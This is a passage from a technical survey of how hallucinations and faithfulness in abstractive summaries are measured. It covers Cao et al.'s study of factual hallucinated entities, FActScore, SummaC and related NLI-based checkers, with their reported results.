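The Google researchers found that over 90% of extrinsic hallucinations were wrong, but they tested summarisers with little world knowledge. A year later, *Hallucinated but Factual! Inspecting the Factuality of Hallucinations in Abstractive Summarization* (Cao, Dong and Cheung, 2021) examined BART, a stronger summariser pretrained on a large body of general text. About half of the names, places and numbers that BART added were correct. These correct additions still lower an entailment score computed against the article.

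### Labelling one entity at a time

Cao and colleagues used BART to summarise 800 XSum articles and extracted 2,838 entities, such as people, places, dates and numbers, from the summaries. Two of the paper's authors and three graduate students labelled the entities. They first asked whether a reader could infer the entity from the article. If not, they looked for it on Wikipedia or Google, and counted it as false if they could neither confirm nor refute it. They used a separate label for entities that BART took from the article but used wrongly.

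| Label | Example | Entities | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supported | "Edinburgh Zoo", named in the article as the home of a panda | 1,921 | 67.7% |
| Unsupported but true | "Cardiff", for a park that the article calls only Marl Park | 441 | 15.5% |
| Unsupported and false | "Waverley", as the name of the café in the Sydney siege | 421 | 14.8% |
| Intrinsic error | "Swansea", a dead man's home town, given as the place where he died | 55 | 1.9% |

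The labellers agreed well, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.81 on 800 of the entities. The paper concludes that more than half of the hallucinated entities are factual. This is true if intrinsic errors are excluded (441 of 862, or 51%), but the share is 48% if they are included.

In the 2020 study, only 10% of BertS2S's summaries with an extrinsic hallucination were true. That figure counts whole summaries, while the 51% for BART counts individual additions, and a summary with one correct and one incorrect addition is false. If BART's 862 additions were scattered at random over the 800 summaries and each had a 51% chance of being true, about 38% of the summaries with at least one addition would contain only true ones. That is still almost four times the BertS2S figure, so the change of unit explains only part of the gap. BART also learned more facts in training, which probably explains some of the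 rest. Another likely reason is that Cao and colleagues looked only at entities, and a sentence can name the right people and still be wrong about what they did.

For these entities, support in the source is a poor proxy for truth. Assuming every supported entity is true, the correlation between the two labels is 0.63, compared with 0.88 for the 2020 summaries. If intrinsic errors are excluded, a perfect faithfulness checker used to test truth would classify about 84% of the entities correctly, while labelling every entity true would be correct for about 85%. The checker would catch all 421 false additions, but more than half of the entities it flagged would be true.

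### Judging truth by what a language model expects

Cao and colleagues wanted to separate the true additions from the false ones without looking anything up. Their classifier, EntFA, works in four steps:

1. It blanks out the entity in the summary, for example "found in a ___ park".
2. A general version of BART, which does not see the article, gives the probability of the original entity in that blank. This is the prior probability.
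3. A second version, trained to fill such blanks in XSum summaries, reads the article as well and gives the posterior probability.
4. The classifier finds the 20 labelled entities with the most similar pair of probabilities, also taking into account whether the entity appears in the article, and gives the new entity their majority label.

The idea is that an article makes a true addition more predictable without stating it. The chameleon article never mentions Cardiff, but it does mention Marl Park and the Welsh branch of the RSPCA, an animal charity, and a model trained on a lot of BBC news can predict the city from these clues. The posterior probability averaged 0.76 for supported entities, 0.60 for true additions and 0.13 for false ones.

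On a test set of 30% of the data, EntFA correctly classified 91.0% of the entities as true or false. Checking whether the entity appears in the article was correct for 81.3%, and a method that mainly tests whether the prior exceeds the posterior was correct for 84.5%. For comparison, calling every entity true would be correct for 85%. In a separate test with three labels, EntFA correctly identified 85% of the true additions but only 56% of the false ones.

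The detector relies mostly on the posterior. Without it, accuracy on truth fell to 85.7%, about what calling everything true would achieve. Dropping the prior lowered the F1 score (a measure that balances missed cases against false alarms) by less than two points. The knowledge behind the posterior seems to come largely from XSum. When Cao and colleagues trained the blank-filling model on CNN and Daily Mail articles instead, it gave many true additions a very low probability. A detector of this kind should therefore do worse on people and places that entered the news after its training.

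The abstract says that the method "strongly correlates with human judgments". The paper reports correlations of 0.183 and 0.268 on two sets of XSum summaries labelled by other researchers. These are higher than the correlations for the other automatic measures (ROUGE-L reached 0.156 and 0.089), but they are not strong. The labels may be part of the reason. One of the two sets comes from the FRANK benchmark, which has an error category for content from outside the article, according to *Mycelium* (2026), a comparison of hallucination benchmarks. A detector that rightly accepts "Cardiff" can score lower against such labels.

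### The dispute over true additions

Researchers disagree about whether "Cardiff" belongs in the summary at all. Maynez and colleagues hold that hallucinations are acceptable if they are true and make a summary better, though they admit there is no consensus. They point out that people naturally draw on what they already know when they summarise a text. A sports report is livelier if its writer understands the game, and a summary for a particular audience has to explain what that audience doesn't know. Ji and colleagues agree that true additions could improve summaries, and note that few researchers have evaluated them.

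The best evidence that true statements can be missing from the source comes from medical writing. In *PlainQAFact*, You and Guo (2025) had people with biomedical training compare 200 plain-language summaries of medical reviews, written by the review authors, with the scientific abstracts. Of the 2,740 sentences in the summaries, 44% explained something rather than restating the abstract, and two thirds of those explanations had no counterpart in it. A rule that treats unsupported sentences as errors would reject about 29% of what these experts wrote for the public.

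Benchmark designers usually count true statements that are not in the source as errors. *Mycelium* lists the labels they use, such as "Baseless Information", "Out-of-Article" and "Extrinsic Information". *TRUE* counts these statements as errors because support is easier to label than truth. *FaithBench* (Bao, Li and colleagues, 2024) does so because people often ask a language model to answer from a given passage, and the answer should then follow the passage even where the passage is wrong. For example, if the passage says that water has a smell, the answer "water is odorless" is a hallucination.

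Bao and colleagues gave true and welcome additions a separate label, "benign", and the ranking of models depends on whether these count as hallucinations. On about 60 difficult summaries per model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the fourth-lowest hallucination rate of ten models (49%) when only clearly unwanted content counted. When benign and doubtful cases also counted, its rate rose to 84% and it tied for seventh-lowest.

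The case for ignoring truth because it makes labelling easier is weaker than it looks. In You and Guo's study, annotators had to decide only whether a sentence contained information from outside the abstract, and their kappa was 0.43. Cao and colleagues' annotators also had to judge truth and reached 0.81, although they labelled single entities, which are simpler. Bao and colleagues did find lower agreement when benign additions were involved, but their annotators also had to judge whether a reader would welcome the addition, which is partly a matter of taste.

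Removing every addition can also introduce errors. *Improving Faithfulness in Abstractive Summarization with Contrast Candidate Generation and Selection* (2021) describes a system that replaces entities in a summary that don't appear in the article with ones that do. When the article contains no correct replacement, the system inserts a wrong one, turning an extrinsic hallucination into an intrinsic one. Replacing "Cardiff" this way would make a true sentence false.

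The strict rule makes sense when readers need to know what a particular document says, as with a contract or a court judgment, but much less sense for a summary meant to inform the public. In both cases, checking whether an addition is true requires evidence from outside the source.

### Changing the premise

An NLI model can use that other evidence without retraining, because it checks a claim against whatever premise it is given. In Cao and colleagues' first example, a BBC article on the migrant crisis quotes "Mr Juncker" addressing the European Parliament, and BART's summary calls him "European Commission President Jean-Claude Juncker". The article gives neither his first name nor his office. An encyclopedia entry from the same period might supply both, in a sentence such as "Jean-Claude Juncker, a politician from Luxembourg, has been President of the European Commission since November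 2014."

The table gives invented but plausible probabilities for the sentence "Jean-Claude Juncker is President of the European Commission" and for a false version in which he is President of the European Council.

| Sentence | Premise | Entailment | Neutral | Contradiction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| President of the Commission (true) | Article | 0.10 | 0.87 | 0.03 |
| President of the Council (false) | Article | 0.08 | 0.88 | 0.04 |
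| President of the Commission (true) | Encyclopedia | 0.96 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| President of the Council (false) | Encyclopedia | 0.03 | 0.12 | 0.85 |

The true sentence and the false one both score low against the article, so the scores don't distinguish between them. The true sentence scores 0.96 against the encyclopedia entry, and the false one scores 0.03.

Only the article supports the rest of BART's summary, which reports what Juncker said in his speech. A checker judging the whole summary therefore needs both the article and the entry, and has to test each claim separately. *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (2026) does this, checking every claim in a summary against the source document and web search results together.

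You and Guo measured the benefit of extra evidence on their medical summaries. Their checker generates questions from a sentence, answers them from the premise and compares the answers. It is not an NLI model, but the choice of premise matters in the same way. The checker had to distinguish summaries made up of the experts' explanations from versions that GPT-4o had made false. With only the abstract as premise, the AUC was 72.7 out of 100. Adding passages from medical textbooks and a clinical reference work raised it to 81.0, while using those passages without the abstract gave 75.4. Retrieving passages for every sentence, including those that restated the abstract, lowered the AUC on the full summaries from 96.4 to 93.2, so extra evidence can make the checker worse where the source is enough.

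### A reference answer as the standard

For questions with a known answer, the trusted text can be very short. *Revisiting NLI* (Balamurali and Cheng, 2025) tested how well an NLI model can mark long answers against a brief reference answer. It used 120 questions from each of five collections, covering trivia, Wikipedia passages, medical exams and questions that require combining several facts. Five language models each answered all 600 questions, giving 3,000 answers. Three people judged whether each answer matched the reference, and the majority decided.

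Balamurali and Cheng reversed the usual arrangement by making the generated answer the premise and the reference the hypothesis. This suits long answers because, for example, two sentences about the nationality of two film directors can entail the reference "yes", but not the reverse. They also added a flag for whether the reference appears word for word in the answer, and combined the two signals using weights learned from 5,000 other questions.

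| Method | Accuracy | Correlation with people (MCC) |
|---|---|---|
| NLI with word-match flag | 84.5% | 0.660 |
| GPT-4o as judge | 83.6% | 0.641 |
| NLI alone | 83.6% | 0.654 |
| BEM, a model trained to compare answers | 82.3% | 0.555 |
| Llama 3.1 8B as judge | 56.2% | 0.004 |
| ROUGE-L | 28.6% | 0.062 |

The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) is the ordinary correlation between two sets of yes/no labels. The abstract gives an accuracy of 89.9%, which doesn't match any figure in the results table.

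The paper doesn't give the share of answers that people judged correct, but its accuracy, F1 and MCC figures together imply that it was about 73%. Calling every answer correct would therefore give an accuracy of about 73%. The same figures imply that the combined method accepted about 83% of the correct answers and rejected about 88% of the wrong ones.

Its lead over GPT-4o is 27 answers in 3,000, which is best treated as a tie. A tie is still impressive for a model that needs a tiny fraction of the computing power. But GPT-4o dates from 2024, and newer judges should be harder to match. Balamurali and Cheng also made both LLM judges reply with a single digit and no reasoning. They blame this restriction for the small Llama model's failure, and it may have held GPT-4o back too.

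Reversing the direction also narrows the test to whether the generated answer entails the reference answer. An answer that contains the reference answer and three false statements still does. The human annotators answered the same narrow question, so the agreement figures don't measure how well the method detects false additions.

Vladika, Soydemir and Matthes (*Correcting Hallucinations in News Summaries*, 2025) used the same reversed arrangement with human-written summaries as references, and it worked less well. Their NLI model too often predicted "neutral" where 25 human raters favoured entailment. A reference summary contains many details, and a good summary that omits one of them does not entail the full reference.

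### Splitting the text and retrieving evidence

Most long texts have no reference answer. Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*, dealt with this by breaking a text into atomic facts, short statements that each carry one piece of information, and checking each one against a large knowledge source. The score of a text is

FActScore = number of atomic facts that the source supports / number of atomic facts in the text

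A model's FActScore is the average score of the texts it wrote, excluding requests it declined. The definition assumes that nobody could dispute whether the source supports a fact, that all facts matter equally, and that the source doesn't contradict itself. Min and colleagues chose biographies and Wikipedia because they nearly meet these conditions.

Splitting sentences into individual facts matters because sentences are often only partly right. ChatGPT's sentences contained 4.4 facts on average, and 40% of them mixed supported and unsupported facts. Human annotators checked biographies that three systems wrote about 183 people, at a cost of about $4 per biography. They found support for 42.5% of InstructGPT's facts, 58.3% of ChatGPT's and 71.5% of those from PerplexityAI, which searches the web before it answers.

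To automate the work, Min and colleagues had a language model split the text into facts, retrieved Wikipedia passages for each one, and asked a second model whether the fact was true or false given those passages. This amounts to testing entailment with a prompted model. In one version, a LLaMA model did the checking, and a fact also had to pass a second test of how likely its words were given Wikipedia. Lage and Ostermann (2025) later repeated the check in *OpenFActScore* with newer open models, including Gemma and Olmo. The table shows the percentage of facts that each checker accepted.

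| Checker | InstructGPT | ChatGPT | PerplexityAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 42.5 | 58.3 | 71.5 |
| ChatGPT without passages | 82.1 | 90.1 | 74.8 |
| ChatGPT with passages | 47.6 | 65.1 | 72.3 |
| LLaMA with passages and second test | 41.1 | 58.7 | 61.6 |
| Gemma with passages | 48.8 | 60.0 | 67.3 |
| Olmo with passages | 67.1 | 78.4 | 82.4 |

Without passages, ChatGPT marked nearly all of InstructGPT's and ChatGPT's statements as true, so the checker needs the passages. Min and colleagues report an error of less than 2%, but no single checker achieved that for all three systems. LLaMA's scores were within two points of the human scores for InstructGPT and ChatGPT but ten points off for PerplexityAI, while ChatGPT with passages came close only for PerplexityAI. A user therefore needs some human labels to know which checker to trust for a new system.

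A percentage can also be accurate even when many of the verdicts on single facts are wrong. LLaMA made more mistakes on individual facts than ChatGPT did, but they largely cancelled out. Most of ChatGPT's mistakes were accepting facts it should have rejected.

Rankings of models by FActScore are much more robust than the scores themselves. Lage and Ostermann used Olmo to split biographies written by ten language models into facts, and Gemma to check those facts. Their scores had a Pearson correlation above 0.99 with the original automatic scores, but were 8 to 25 points lower than those from the original ChatGPT checker. GPT-4's score fell from 73.1 to 50.1. A FActScore can show that one model is more accurate than another, but it isn't safe to read a score of 50 as meaning that 50% of a model's facts are true.

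FActScore also ignores omissions, so a model can raise its score by writing less. In *Comprehensiveness Metrics for Automatic Evaluation of Factual Recall in Text Generation*, Dejl, Barry and colleagues (2025) measure omissions by reversing the entailment test, much as Balamurali and Cheng do. They extract the relevant facts from background texts and count how many the answer entails.

### When the evidence is silent or wrong

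FActScore labels a fact "not supported" both when Wikipedia contradicts it and when Wikipedia doesn't mention it. Min and colleagues examined 30 of PerplexityAI's unsupported facts. Thirteen were each contradicted by a single sentence in Wikipedia. Another seven were labeled unsupported mostly because the relevant page lacked something it would be expected to include, such as an actor's donations to charity. Inferring that a claim is false because the page omits it is reasonable for a famous film role but weak for a donation. Three of the 30 labels were wrong. For example, annotators rejected PerplexityAI's claim that Zamfir Arbore worked for the newspaper *Românul* because it isn't on his Wikipedia page, although it is on the newspaper's page.

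Such gaps are common. *AFCS* (2026) checked 1,000 factual questions against a Wikipedia corpus. For 22.4% of them, the corpus had no article on the subject, and for another 22.1%, it had an article but the answer could not be verified from it. Even a flawless checker limited to that corpus would find no support for the correct answer to 445 of the questions. Gaps in Wikipedia may also distort comparisons within FActScore, where ChatGPT's score fell from 80% for the best-known people to 16% for the most obscure. ChatGPT surely has less information about obscure people, but Wikipedia often does too, and FActScore counts true facts missing from Wikipedia as errors.

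The simplest remedy is to separate "neutral" from "contradiction". A test of faithfulness can treat them the same way, but in a test of truth, "neutral" only means that the evidence doesn't settle whether the claim is true. *LLMpedia* (2026), which checks encyclopedia articles written by a language model, includes this distinction as a fixed rule in its LLM judge's instructions. Without the rule, the judge would treat missing evidence as refutation and overcount false claims.

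Retrieval can also find the wrong text. You and Guo's system gave a low score to a true sentence describing the contraceptive patch as a small adhesive square. It had retrieved a passage on dressing skin grafts and answered its own question with "petrolatum-infused gauze strip". Vladika and colleagues saw a milder form of the problem when they had language models repair planted errors in news summaries. An LLM judge rated the factuality of one system's repairs at 67 out of 100 with the original article, between 49 and 60 with search-engine snippets, and 50 or 51 with passages from full web pages.

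The evidence and the claim can also date from different times. An encyclopedia entry written today says that Juncker left office in 2019, so a checker might reject the statement that he "is" President, which was true when the BBC published its article. *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) reports the opposite error, in which a checker accepted claims based on outdated or ambiguous evidence. The checker also accepted compound claims when the evidence covered only part of them. Splitting compound claims more finely would help, but according to *TriQua* (2026), which checks every component of a claim separately, such checks can be too strict and raise more false alarms.

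## Scoring sentence by sentence: the 2019 re-ranking test and SummaC

The 2020 Google study gave whole articles to an NLI model trained on single sentences. A year earlier, in *Ranking Generated Summaries by Correctness*, Falke, Ribeiro and colleagues (2019) had split the article and the summary into sentences and compared them in pairs, with mostly disappointing results. Laban and colleagues later used the same scoring rule in SummaC and got much better agreement with people. They blamed earlier failures on giving NLI models text in pieces of the wrong size, but that can't explain the 2019 results, because Falke and colleagues had used pieces of the same size as SummaC did.

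### The best match for each sentence

One source sentence can be enough to support a summary sentence, but every summary sentence needs support. The 2019 rule therefore takes the highest entailment probability for each summary sentence and averages these maxima:

score = (1/n) × Σ_j max_d P(d entails s_j)

Here s_1 to s_n are the sentences of the summary, and d runs over all the sentences of the source.

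To test the rule, Falke and colleagues collected labels for summaries of CNN and Daily Mail articles. Crowdworkers earned $0.20 per summary for judging whether each sentence was correct "given the information in the article". Unsupported additions counted as incorrect, so the labels measure faithfulness to the article. A summary was labeled incorrect if any of its sentences was. The combined labels from nine workers per summary agreed with those of two lab members at a kappa of 0.74, and adding more workers did not improve agreement.

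The labels are stricter than the score. A summary with four perfectly supported sentences and one invented sentence can score 0.80, higher than a fully faithful summary whose sentences all score 0.75.

### Choosing among candidate summaries

A summariser usually generates many candidate summaries and outputs the most probable one. Falke and colleagues re-ranked the candidates by entailment score instead. They used one summariser to produce five candidates for each of 200 articles, and labelled each of the 1,000 summaries as faithful or unfaithful. For 107 of the articles, the candidates included both kinds. A perfect scoring model would pick a faithful summary for every one of these 107 articles, so the test shows how close each model came to the best achievable result. The Google study could not show this.

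They tried BERT, trained on MultiNLI, and four older neural networks:

| Ranked by | Unfaithful summaries in first place | Errors removed | Errors introduced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summariser's own order | 42.1% | | |
| BERT | 28.0% | 25 | 10 |
| InferSent | 38.3% | 24 | 20 |
| ESIM | 39.3% | 23 | 20 |
| SSE | 45.8% | 18 | 22 |
| Decomposable attention | 51.4% | 13 | 23 |

Picking at random would have put an unfaithful summary first 50.7% of the time. Two of the models made the ranking worse, and two improved it by only three or four summaries. Only BERT's improvement is clearly more than luck. If re-ranking made no real difference, a split as uneven as 25 to 10 would occur only about 2% of the time.

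The team then re-ranked summaries of 100 new articles with ESIM, and the share of unfaithful summaries rose from 26% to 29%. ESIM removed 11 errors and introduced 14, a difference that could easily be due to chance, though later papers, including SummaC, cite the result as evidence that re-ranking by entailment can increase errors. The team never tried their best model, a fine-tuned BERT, on new articles because, according to a footnote, it was not available when they did this evaluation. The second test was also harder in one respect, because ESIM ranked 100 candidates per article instead of five, which made it more likely that an unfaithful summary would score very highly.

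### A house built for inspection

A simpler test used 373 source sentences, each paired with one faithful and one unfaithful summary sentence on the same content. ESIM did best among the models, but still scored the unfaithful sentence at least as high as the faithful one in 32.4% of cases. The figure was 35.9% for BERT and 16.1% for people.

One source sentence reports that a home built for Malcolm Fraser, a former Australian prime minister, and his wife had opened for inspection a day after his death. The faithful summary sentence is "the home was built for former prime minister malcolm fraser and his wife tamie". The unfaithful one is "the home was built for inspection, just a day after his sudden passing". The models gave these probabilities of entailment:

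| NLI model | Faithful sentence | Unfaithful sentence |
|---|---|---|
| InferSent | 34% | 99% |
| SSE | 54% | 99% |
| Decomposable attention | 86% | 96% |
| ESIM | 94% | 96% |
| BERT | 99% | 96% |

BERT alone put the two in the right order, but it too was almost certain that the unfaithful sentence followed from the source.

Falke and colleagues suspected that the models relied on shared words. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, had shown how MultiNLI teaches this habit. They described three shortcuts, each a special case of the one above it, and counted how often each gives the right answer in the training data:

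| Shortcut: assume that a premise entails | Example of a wrong inference | Training pairs that fit | Training pairs that don't |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any sentence made from its words | The doctor was paid by the actor → The doctor paid the actor | 2,158 | 261 |
| Any unbroken stretch of its words | The doctor near the actor danced → The actor danced | 1,274 | 72 |
| Any complete clause or phrase in it | If the artist slept, the actor ran → The artist slept | 1,004 | 58 |

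When all the words of the hypothesis appear in the premise, answering "entailment" is right 89% of the time, so training does little to make a model learn anything subtler. McCoy and colleagues built HANS, a test set of 30,000 pairs, half of which the shortcuts get wrong. BERT and three older models were almost always right where the shortcuts worked, but most accuracies were below 10% where the shortcuts failed, compared with 50% for guessing. BERT misclassified every pair in which the subject and object were swapped.

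The problem persists in models of this kind. *UNMASK* (2026), which describes a method for finding such shortcuts, reports that a small BERT model scored 84.6% on MultiNLI but 9.5% on the HANS pairs where word overlap misleads. Training designed to counter the shortcuts raised the HANS score to 54.3%, which is little better than guessing, and results varied widely between training runs.

This is a serious weakness for checking summaries, because many summarisers build sentences by joining pieces of the source. Both the sentence about the inspection and the faithful one can be made by deleting words from the source sentence. A model that measured only overlap would have given them the same score, so overlap doesn't explain why InferSent gave them 34% and 99%. Falke and colleagues also suggested that news text differs too much from the text the models were trained on, which might explain some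 of what overlap doesn't.

### How SummaC calculates its score

SummaC starts by running an NLI model on every pair of a source sentence and a summary sentence. Laban and colleagues illustrate this with a document of four sentences and a summary of three. These are the entailment probabilities:

| | Summary sentence 1 | Summary sentence 2 | Summary sentence 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source sentence 1 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.04 |
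| Source sentence 2 | 0.98 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Source sentence 3 | 0.43 | 0.99 | 0.00 |
| Source sentence 4 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| **Highest** | **0.98** | **0.99** | **0.04** |

The untrained version, SummaC-ZS ("zero-shot"), averages the bottom row, as the 2019 rule would, and gets 0.67. Nothing in the document supports the third summary sentence, and without it the score would be 0.985. Given the whole document and the whole summary at once, the NLI model assigned entailment a probability of 0.91 and missed the error.

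The maximum depends on a single entry, which may be wrong. The trained version, SummaC-Conv, therefore uses the whole column:

1. It sorts the entries of each column into bins of equal width. With five bins, the first column above has two entries below 0.2, one between 0.4 and 0.6, and one above 0.8, so its counts are 2, 0, 1, 0 and 1.
2. A convolution layer, which here amounts to one learned weight per bin, turns the counts into a score for the summary sentence.
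3. The summary's score is the average over its sentences.

The actual model has 50 bins. Its weights are trained on 10,000 artificial examples, some of which a program edited to make them unfaithful. This training does not change the NLI model.

Both versions average over the summary's sentences, so they can still miss a single invented claim. Using the lowest of the maxima instead would give the example a score of 0.04, but when Laban and colleagues tried this, balanced accuracy fell from 72.1% to 68.8%.

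One likely reason is noise in the NLI model. If the lowest score decides the result, one wrongly low score is enough to fail a faithful summary. A better model should therefore make the minimum more competitive, and there is some evidence that it does. In *Stretching Sentence-pair NLI Models to Reason over Long Documents and Clusters*, Schuster, Chen and colleagues (2022) used a stronger NLI model and ran it a second time on the best-matching source sentences. With this setup, the minimum did better than the average on four of SummaC's six datasets, though the overall gain was only 0.2 points.

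The human labels may also favour averaging. Zhang, Feng and Zhou (2026), in *Averaging Bias*, had five LLM judges rate every sentence in about 22,000 summaries from four benchmarks, where people had given each summary a single overall label. On two benchmarks, that label correlated better with the average of the sentence ratings than with the minimum for all five judges. On the other two, it did so for three of the five. An annotator then checked 78 sentences that all five judges had rejected in summaries labelled faithful, and found that 61 were unfaithful. People who label whole summaries seem to forgive an isolated error, so a lenient checker can agree with them better than a strict and more accurate one. The 2019 labels should suffer less from this, because the crowdworkers judged each sentence separately.

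### Results on six datasets

Laban et al. collected six sets of labelled summaries, including those of Falke et al. and Maynez et al., and reduced all the labels to faithful or unfaithful. The four columns on the right show balanced accuracy in percent. QuestEval, which generates and answers questions, was the best earlier method.

| Dataset | Test summaries | Faithful | NLI on whole document | QuestEval | SummaC-ZS | SummaC-Conv |
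|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falke (CoGenSumm) | 400 | 49.8% | 57.6 | 62.6 | 70.4 | 64.7 |
| Maynez (XSumFaith) | 1,250 | 10.2% | 57.5 | 62.1 | 58.4 | 66.4 |
| Polytope | 634 | 6.6% | 61.0 | 70.3 | 62.0 | 62.7 |
| FactCC | 503 | 85.0% | 61.3 | 66.6 | 83.8 | 89.5 |
| SummEval | 850 | 90.6% | 66.6 | 72.5 | 78.7 | 81.7 |
| FRANK | 1,575 | 33.2% | 63.6 | 82.1 | 79.0 | 81.6 |
| **Average** | | | **61.3** | **69.4** | **72.1** | **74.4** |

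SummaC-Conv scored 74.4%, the best result at the time and five points above QuestEval. SummaC was also about 20 times faster than QuestEval, processing around 430 documents a minute.

Much of SummaC-Conv's lead comes from one dataset, FactCC. SummaC-Conv was trained on artificial examples made by the same researchers as that dataset, which may have given it an advantage there. On the other five datasets, SummaC-Conv averages 71.4%, QuestEval 69.9% and SummaC-ZS 69.7%. Every method's cut-off was also chosen separately for each dataset using labelled summaries, so accuracy is likely to be lower on a new kind of text without labels. The low scores on Polytope are less informative about SummaC because, as Schuster and colleagues point out, that dataset's annotators also counted omissions as errors, which an entailment score isn't meant to detect.

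On the Maynez data, splitting the article into sentences barely helped SummaC-ZS, which scored 58.4% against 57.5% for the whole-document model. A crude check for names in the summary that are missing from the article did better than either, at 63.3%, and SummaC-Conv reached 66.4%. The AUCs, which need no cut-off, show a similar pattern, with 59.4 out of 100 for the whole-document model, 58.0 for SummaC-ZS and 70.2 for SummaC-Conv. The whole-document AUC is far below the 79 estimated for the Google study, so a badly chosen cut-off can't explain the gap between the two studies.

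### Was the size of the pieces to blame?

Laban and colleagues tested their explanation by varying the size of the pieces for two NLI models. One had learned from MultiNLI only. The other, SummaC's default, had also learned from VitaminC, a collection of Wikipedia claims that come with both a sentence that supports the claim and one that doesn't. These are the balanced accuracies of SummaC-ZS:

| Pieces of the source | Pieces of the summary | MultiNLI | MultiNLI and VitaminC |
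|---|---|---|---|
| Whole text | Whole text | 56.4 | 72.1 |
| Whole text | Sentences | 57.4 | 73.1 |
| Paragraphs | Sentences | 65.2 | 72.6 |
| Two sentences | Sentences | 71.2 | 72.5 |
| Sentences | Sentences | 70.3 | 72.1 |

Splitting both texts into sentences raised accuracy by 14 points for the MultiNLI model but made no difference for the default model, which did best when the source was left whole. Some NLI models are therefore sensitive to the size of the pieces, a weakness that better training data can remove. The paper still recommends splitting into sentences, mainly because SummaC-Conv did well with them, but SummaC-Conv needs a split source, so it has no whole-document result for comparison.

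The choice of NLI model mattered at least as much. With the same max-then-average rule, decomposable attention scored 56.9% and the default model scored 72.1%. Laban and colleagues say the older models transferred poorly to summaries.

The 373 sentence pairs are an even cleaner test, since each comparison is between two sentences, which need no splitting. Barrantes and Herudek (2020), in *Adversarial NLI for Factual Correctness in Text Summarisation Models*, retested BERT on these pairs and added two newer models, XLNet and RoBERTa. They tested each model after training on MultiNLI alone, and again after further training on Adversarial NLI, a set of examples that people wrote to fool existing models.

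| NLI model | Trained on | Pairs in the wrong order |
|---|---|---|
| ESIM, 2019 test | SNLI | 32.4% |
| BERT, 2019 test | MultiNLI | 35.9% |
| BERT, 2020 test | MultiNLI | 28.7% |
| BERT, 2020 test | MultiNLI, Adversarial NLI | 24.7% |
| XLNet, 2020 test | MultiNLI | 20.6% |
| XLNet, 2020 test | MultiNLI, Adversarial NLI | 19.0% |
| RoBERTa, 2020 test | MultiNLI | 21.4% |
| RoBERTa, 2020 test | MultiNLI, Adversarial NLI | 17.4% |
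| People | | 16.1% |

Within about a year, a better model had nearly halved the error rate and come within five pairs of human performance. Not all of this progress is real, because BERT itself improved by seven points between the two tests for reasons that Barrantes and Herudek could not identify. Some of the remaining errors are also doubtful. In one pair, the sentences differ only in that one says "departmental elections" and the other "the departmental elections", yet only the second is labelled correct. Other errors are genuine, including one of the same kind as the house built for inspection. A man called Saleh described a militant who appears in several videos, and RoBERTa gave a much higher score to the summary sentence in which Saleh himself appears in them.

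The tasks differed as well. In Falke and colleagues' test, the task was to pick the best of several summaries of the same article, which often share most of their sentences. In SummaC's benchmark, it was to judge whether summaries of different articles are faithful, and a score can do better there if it reflects that some articles or summarisers produce more errors than others. The two papers therefore differ in both model and task, but not in the size of the pieces of text they score.

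Document length matters when it exceeds the model's input limit. NLI models of this generation typically process about 512 tokens (words or parts of words) at a time, and the documents in SummaC's benchmark average 679. Schuster and colleagues found that their model worked well on premises much longer than those in its training data, as long as the claim was short and the premise fitted within the limit. For short claims with premises over 512 tokens, truncating the premise gave an F1 score of 0.21, while checking it sentence by sentence gave 0.41.

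### Claims that no single sentence supports

Comparing single sentences assumes that one source sentence contains all the evidence for each claim. In *Fine-Grained Natural Language Inference Based Faithfulness Evaluation for Diverse Summarisation Tasks*, Zhang, Xu and Perez-Beltrachini (2024) estimated from shared words that 18% to 48% of summary sentences, depending on the dataset, combine several source sentences. At least half of these combinations draw on source sentences too far apart to fit in a window of five sentences. In government reports, 64% span 15 sentences or more.

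One example is a summary sentence about Lufthansa, which reports a new legal challenge to a pilots' strike and says the strike could lead to the cancellation of more than 1,000 flights. The article supports the legal challenge, with evidence spread over two sentences, but not the number of flights. No source sentence came close to entailing the whole summary sentence. After a program split the summary sentence in two, the best score for the legal challenge was more than ten times the best score for the whole sentence. It was more than four times the best score for the cancellations, so the split also showed which half was wrong.

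Their own method, InFusE, builds a premise for each summary sentence. It ranks the source sentences by entailment and adds them one at a time until the probability of "neutral" stops falling. The table shows AUCs for three ways of using the same NLI model:

| Source texts | Whole document | SummaC-ZS | InFusE |
|---|---|---|---|
| XSum news | 72.8 | 70.3 | 73.4 |
| CNN and Daily Mail news | 64.4 | 74.5 | 76.2 |
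| Government reports | 79.2 | 79.4 | 80.5 |
| arXiv papers | 62.8 | 69.4 | 71.4 |
| Chemistry papers | 50.2 | 54.4 | 54.1 |
| Meeting transcripts | 37.1 | 48.2 | 52.2 |
| Groups of news articles | 44.8 | 50.2 | 53.2 |

Scoring against the whole article beats SummaC-ZS only on XSum, which fits the results on the Maynez data. XSum articles are short, and their one-sentence summaries often draw on several parts of the text. On the long documents, the comparison is unfair to the whole-document method, which had to split the text into chunks and average their scores, even when some chunks held no relevant evidence. The last three sets, with 90 summaries each, are too small for precise figures, but none of the methods did much better than guessing on them.

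Pronouns cause trouble in both the source and the summary. Suppose an article says "The minister met the mayor. She resigned on Tuesday." The second sentence alone doesn't show who resigned, so it can't properly support "The mayor resigned on Tuesday", even if that is what the article means. A summary sentence that begins with "She" may also match a source sentence about a different woman. All the methods that Zhang and colleagues examined gave fairly high scores to sentences with wrong references, though the study had few examples of these. They also looked at unfaithful sentences that InFusE had scored close to 1. Most differed from the source only in a few words or in word order, so a better premise had not solved the overlap problem.

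The max-then-average rule gives the same sentences the same score in any order, so it cannot detect when events are told in the wrong order. *Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts* (Zheng, Lapata and Pan, 2025) tests this with 1,303 summaries of stories and television episodes, whose sources average 4,200 words. GPT-4o mini retold the events in the wrong order, so that each statement stayed true but the causes and effects changed. SummaC-ZS had an AUC of 51.6 and SummaC-Conv 55.9, where guessing gives 50. GPT-4o mini, which read both texts in full, did best with 64.2. These errors are artificial and may be rare in real summaries, and newer language models might well do better.

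### Long documents

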